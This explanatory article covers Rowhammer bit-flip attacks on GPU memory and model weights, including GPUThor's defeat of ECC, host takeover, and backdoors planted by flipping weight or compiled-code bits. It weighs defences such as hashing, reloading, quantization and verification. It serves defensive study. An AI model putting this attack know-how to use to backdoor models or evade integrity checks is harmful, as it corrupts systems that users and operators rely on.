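Three flips here look exactly like one flip in bit 4. The hardware records a successful repair, although four bits are now wrong.

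NVIDIA doesn't publish its error-correcting code, but tests on the A6000 suggest that it works on the same principle, with 8 check bits for every 16 bytes of data. The code would have repaired all eight of GPUHammer's flips, because each was the only flip in its row.

### GPUThor

A year later, a larger team produced flips close enough together to defeat this protection. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, tested four banks on each of four workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. These are the results with ECC off:

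| Card | Flips per gigabyte | Double flips within 16 bytes | Triple flips within 16 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |

Earlier attacks on the A6000 had produced far fewer flips. GPUHammer caused 16 per gigabyte, and three attacks from 2026 called GeForge, GPUBreach and GDDRHammer caused 18, 45 and 758.

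ECC would still have repaired nearly all of GPUThor's flips, though an attacker needs only a few that it doesn't repair. The A5000 had about 94,000 flips in its four banks, and fewer than 1% of them shared a 16-byte block with another flip.

The team could test ECC directly only on the A6000, because the cloud provider that rented out the other three cards did not let customers turn it on. Across the four banks, they caused 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't correct, and one triple flip that it miscorrected to another wrong value. Each detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets the card. These errors occurred about once an hour on average, though The Hacker News reports one every two hours, from a test of a single bank.

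With ECC on, an ordinary program on the A6000 also gained full administrator control of the host computer. The attack took about four days to prepare and less than two minutes to carry out. Detecting an error did not prevent the attack, because programs on the card could keep using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before the card stopped them.

With ECC on, the paper shows such takeovers only for the A6000. The Next Web's article *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) overstates this result by reporting them on all four cards.

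### What GPUThor means for a model's weights

Neither GPUHammer nor GPUThor installed a backdoor. GPUThor makes a backdoor more plausible when ECC is off, because flippable cells are no longer scarce. Four banks of the A5000 contained 94,000 of them, about four times as many as Li and colleagues had when they tested OneFlip on two desktop computers. But such a dense pattern of flips would also cause many unintended flips, and these badly weakened OneFlip when Roy and colleagues reran it.

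With ECC on, a lasting change to a weight takes at least three flips in the same 16 bytes, which hold eight 16-bit weights. ECC's attempted repair then corrupts a fourth bit, whose position the attacker can't choose. One such error in four banks would mean roughly a hundred across the A6000's 384 or so banks, although a single case is a weak basis for an estimate. Searching every bank would take more than a year at the researchers' rate of one a day. The chance that one of these errors would fall on a useful bit of a useful weight seems small.

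Taking over the host computer is the more serious threat. An attacker with administrator access can probably rewrite a model's weights directly, without needing flippable memory cells and with no limit on the number of changes. This attacker would be like the one in Eclypsium's demonstrations, but would have started with only an ordinary program on the card.

### NVIDIA's reply and the untested cards

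NVIDIA published new guidance in August 2026, which OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, passed on to its members. According to OSG, NVIDIA still recommends ECC but says it is not a complete solution. It advises operators to combine ECC with an IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and to review who shares each card. A driver update alone does not fix the problem.

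NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover. Consistent with this, the attacks that use detected errors worked only with the IOMMU off. But Lin and colleagues also report a takeover with the IOMMU on, using the one triple flip that escaped detection. *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*, from University of Toronto Mississauga, reports that GPUBreach had already bypassed the IOMMU through a flaw in the GPU's drivers.

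Monitoring errors looks promising because an attacker searching for double and triple flips will normally cause many more single flips, and the card counts each one it repairs. But the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand repairs, so an operator needs to react to the first sharp rise. An undetected triple flip is counted as just one more repair.

GPUThor produced no flips on several other cards:

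| Memory | Cards without flips |
|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX 3080 (laptop version), A10, L4, L40, and workstation cards of the newer Ada generation |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 |
| HBM2 | A30 |

The test covered one gigabyte on each card. CyberInsider (2026) reports that NVIDIA also cites the absence of flips on HBM2e, the memory in the A100. The cards may still be vulnerable, since the number of flips found on the A6000 rose from 16 per gigabyte to more than 114,000 as the attacks improved.

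The published tests did not include HBM3, used in the H100, or GDDR7, used in the RTX 5090. Both have ECC built into the chips, and TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that cards with built-in ECC turn it on automatically. This ECC probably hides single flips, but several flips close together could still get through. According to Lin and colleagues, the lasting solution is stronger error-correcting codes and memory that counts how often programs access each row, both of which require new hardware.

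### Checksums

Software can also detect changed weights. The simplest way is to compute a checksum, a short number derived from the weights, when the model loads and again while it runs.

Suppose the checksum of a group of weights is their sum. The weights 5, −3, 44 and 7 add up to 53. If a flip in the sign bit turns 5 into −123, the sum becomes −75 and the defender knows something has changed. But flipping the bit worth 32 in both 5 and 44 turns them into 37 and 12, and the sum is still 53.

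A long cryptographic hash closes this gap. Changing any bit of the input changes the hash unpredictably, and nobody can feasibly find a different set of weights with the same hash. A shorter signature saves storage but misses more changes. If signatures behave randomly, a 2-bit one misses one change in four and a 16-bit one misses one in 65,536. RADAR (2021) checks the weights while the model runs and tries to recover the lost accuracy. HASHTAG, a related defence, uses hash signatures.

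Most of the time needed to compute a checksum goes to reading the weights. On a card that reads 500 gigabytes per second, one pass over a 16-gigabyte language model takes at least 32 milliseconds. Doing this once a minute would take about 0.05% of the card's time. Doing it before every token would roughly double the reading for a single user, because the model already reads nearly all its weights to produce each token. A defence can avoid the second pass by computing the checksum as the model reads the weights.

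Some defences watch only selected weights. The *NeuroPots* presentation at USENIX Security explains the difficulty they address: an attacker might flip any weight in the model. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues, describes how they work. NeuroPots and a similar method use gradients to find important weights, encode keys in them, and check the keys while the model runs. DeepAttest fine-tunes the model to put a fingerprint in its weights, which trusted hardware verifies.

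Chen, Liu and colleagues rate all three defences as fully effective against three earlier attacks on weights. Those attacks use gradients to choose their bits, as do two of the defences. OneFlip instead chooses weights by their bit patterns, and the flip has almost no effect on ordinary inputs. A defence that protects only the weights most important for ordinary accuracy might therefore miss the flip, but a hash of all the weights would detect it.

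A full hash should include biases and scale factors, since some attacks change those. It detects a flip only at the next check, after the model may already have answered the attacker's query. It also helps little against an attack during fine-tuning, such as DeepVenom, because fine-tuning is supposed to change the weights.

### Reloading a clean copy

An operator can also replace the weights with a trusted copy at regular intervals. This removes any backdoor that exists only in the running model, even if the operator hasn't detected it and doesn't know its trigger.

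How long it takes to reload the weights depends on the size of the model and the speed of storage. At 5 gigabytes per second, loading 16 gigabytes takes about three seconds, and the service needs a second copy of the model to keep answering during the reload. Reloading only the part whose checksum has changed is faster.

The reloaded copy has to come from somewhere the attacker can't reach. Operating systems often keep recently used files in main memory, and Groan's attacker alters a shared copy of a published encoder there. A program that reloads the file could get the altered version. Reloading also doesn't fix the faulty memory cell. An attacker who has already found it can flip the same bit again if the weights return to the same place in memory, so hourly reloading could still leave the backdoor active for most of each hour. If the attacker altered the saved file, as DeepVenom does,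 reloading restores the backdoor.

### Weights that can't change much

Another approach is to limit the damage that flipped bits can do. GPUHammer's flip was so destructive because it hit an exponent bit. Quantized weights have no exponent bits. Chen, Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers needed 2 to 23 times as many flips to ruin quantized models as full-precision ones.

Binary weights take this further. Each weight is one bit, which stands for plus or minus a scale factor shared by many weights. Suppose a trigger drives a neuron's output to 10. This is the most that one flip can add to the target class's score:

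| Format | Largest increase in the weight | Largest increase in the score |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, step 0.01 | 1.28 | 12.8 |
| Binary, scale 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.0 |

The 8-bit figure is for a negative weight whose sign bit flips from 1 to 0. An attacker would need at least 13 flips in the binary weights to match it. Binary weights usually lower the model's accuracy, and its makers normally have to train it for this format.

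Limiting the range of each weight protects against general damage better than against backdoors. SoleFlip installs a backdoor in an 8-bit model by flipping one bit, because a modest change is enough when the trigger is well chosen. Binary weights still need scale factors, and flipping a bit in a scale factor changes every weight that shares it. Keeping the weights secret does not solve the problem either, judging by *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026).

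Other defences, such as the split matrices proposed against ProFlip and the early exits in *Aegis*, make an attack harder but do not reliably prevent it. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) proposes a defence for language models that requires no further training.

### Proving that a flip can't matter

Formal verification is an attempt to prove that no set of up to n bit flips can change a model's answer. The restricted range of quantized weights makes this easier.

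Suppose a model scores a stop sign 6 points for "stop" and 4 for "speed limit", a lead of 2 points. The last layer has 8-bit weights with a step of 0.01, so one flip changes a weight by at most 1.28. If no neuron feeding that layer has an output above 1.5 for this image, a flip can change one score by at most

1.28 × 1.5 = 1.92

This is less than the lead, so no single flip in the last layer's weights can change the answer. Two flips could shift the scores by up to 3.84, so this calculation does not rule out that they could change the answer.

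A flip in an earlier layer is harder to analyse because it affects all the layers after it. A verifier has to calculate the range of values each later neuron could take, and these ranges can become too wide to prove anything. It can't try every combination of flips either, because ResNet-18 has about 88 million weight bits, which gives nearly 4 × 10^15 possible pairs.

Backdoors also make verification harder, because the proof above applies to only one clean image. If a trigger can drive a neuron's output to 10, a single flip could change a score by 12.8 points. A useful guarantee would have to cover every image with every trigger the attacker might use, but some of those triggers fool the model without any flips, so the guarantee would often be false. Verification can show that a model tolerates accidental faults on particular inputs, but it offers much less protection against an attacker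 who also controls the input. It also doesn't detect flips that have already happened.

### Flips in the program

All of these defences protect the weights, but an attacker can also change the instructions that process them. Some developers use a compiler to turn a trained model into a standalone program, which runs faster. The model's structure is then part of the machine code, separate from the weights.

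Chen, Liu and colleagues (NDSS 2025) flipped bits in the code of compiled models. Across 16 models, they found an average of 16,599 bits per model that could ruin it if flipped. Their attacker runs a program on the same machine and knows the model's structure, but not its weights or training data.

To find suitable bits, the attacker compiles models with the same structure but different weights and looks for flips that ruin all of them. About 70% of the bits found this way also worked on the victim's model, compared with 2% of randomly chosen bits. The researchers then flipped bits in real DDR4 memory, attacking nine compiled models five times each. These are three of the results:

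| Compiled model | Average flips | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 1.4 | 87.2% → 10.0% |
| DenseNet-121, MNIST | 1.2 | 99.1% → 11.2% |
| DenseNet-121, quantized, CIFAR-10 | 1.6 | 78.5% → 10.2% |

None of the programs crashed in these tests, but the models' accuracy fell to about chance level on all three datasets, which have ten classes each, and quantization barely helped.

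A single flip can do this in several ways. One flip changed a comparison so that every parallel part of the program skipped its share of the calculation. Another made the program write its results two bytes away from where it later read them, which turned 0.69 into about 169 million.

These attacks don't change the weights, so a checksum of the weights would still match. For the same reason, Chen, Liu and colleagues conclude that none of the five weight defences they considered would help. Protections built into a machine-learning framework, such as the extension that Guo, Liu and colleagues propose in *ModelShield*, also don't automatically protect a program that runs without the framework.

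Hashing the instructions as well as the weights would reveal the change, since compiled code should stay the same while it runs. The check is safest outside the model's own program, because the attacker could otherwise flip bits in the check itself. *BITSHIELD* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same research group, describes a defence for compiled models.

These flips cause general damage, and the attack has no trigger. Some made a model give the same answer to almost every input, but the attacker could not reliably choose that answer. It is not yet known whether a few flips in the code could install a working backdoor.

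### Scanning again after release

A scan before release can't find a backdoor that an attacker installs later. Scanning the saved file again doesn't help, because the flipped bits exist only in memory. Repeated scans of the model in memory could find a patch backdoor like TBT's, and the defender can compare them with the scan made before release. Natural backdoors cause many false alarms in a single scan, but they should appear both before and after release, so a class that has suddenly become much easier to reach is better evidence of tampering.

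An attacker using Rowhammer may find it hard to hide a flipped bit from repeated scans. A flippable cell normally flips in only one direction, so the attacker can't easily undo the change before the next scan. An attacker who can write to memory directly can restore the original value in time.

If the weights are supposed to stay fixed, comparing hashes is more reliable than searching for a trigger and takes less computation. Trigger scans are more useful when the weights have changed for legitimate reasons, such as fine-tuning, and no trusted hash exists for the new version. The defender then has to judge from the model's behaviour whether someone has planted a backdoor.
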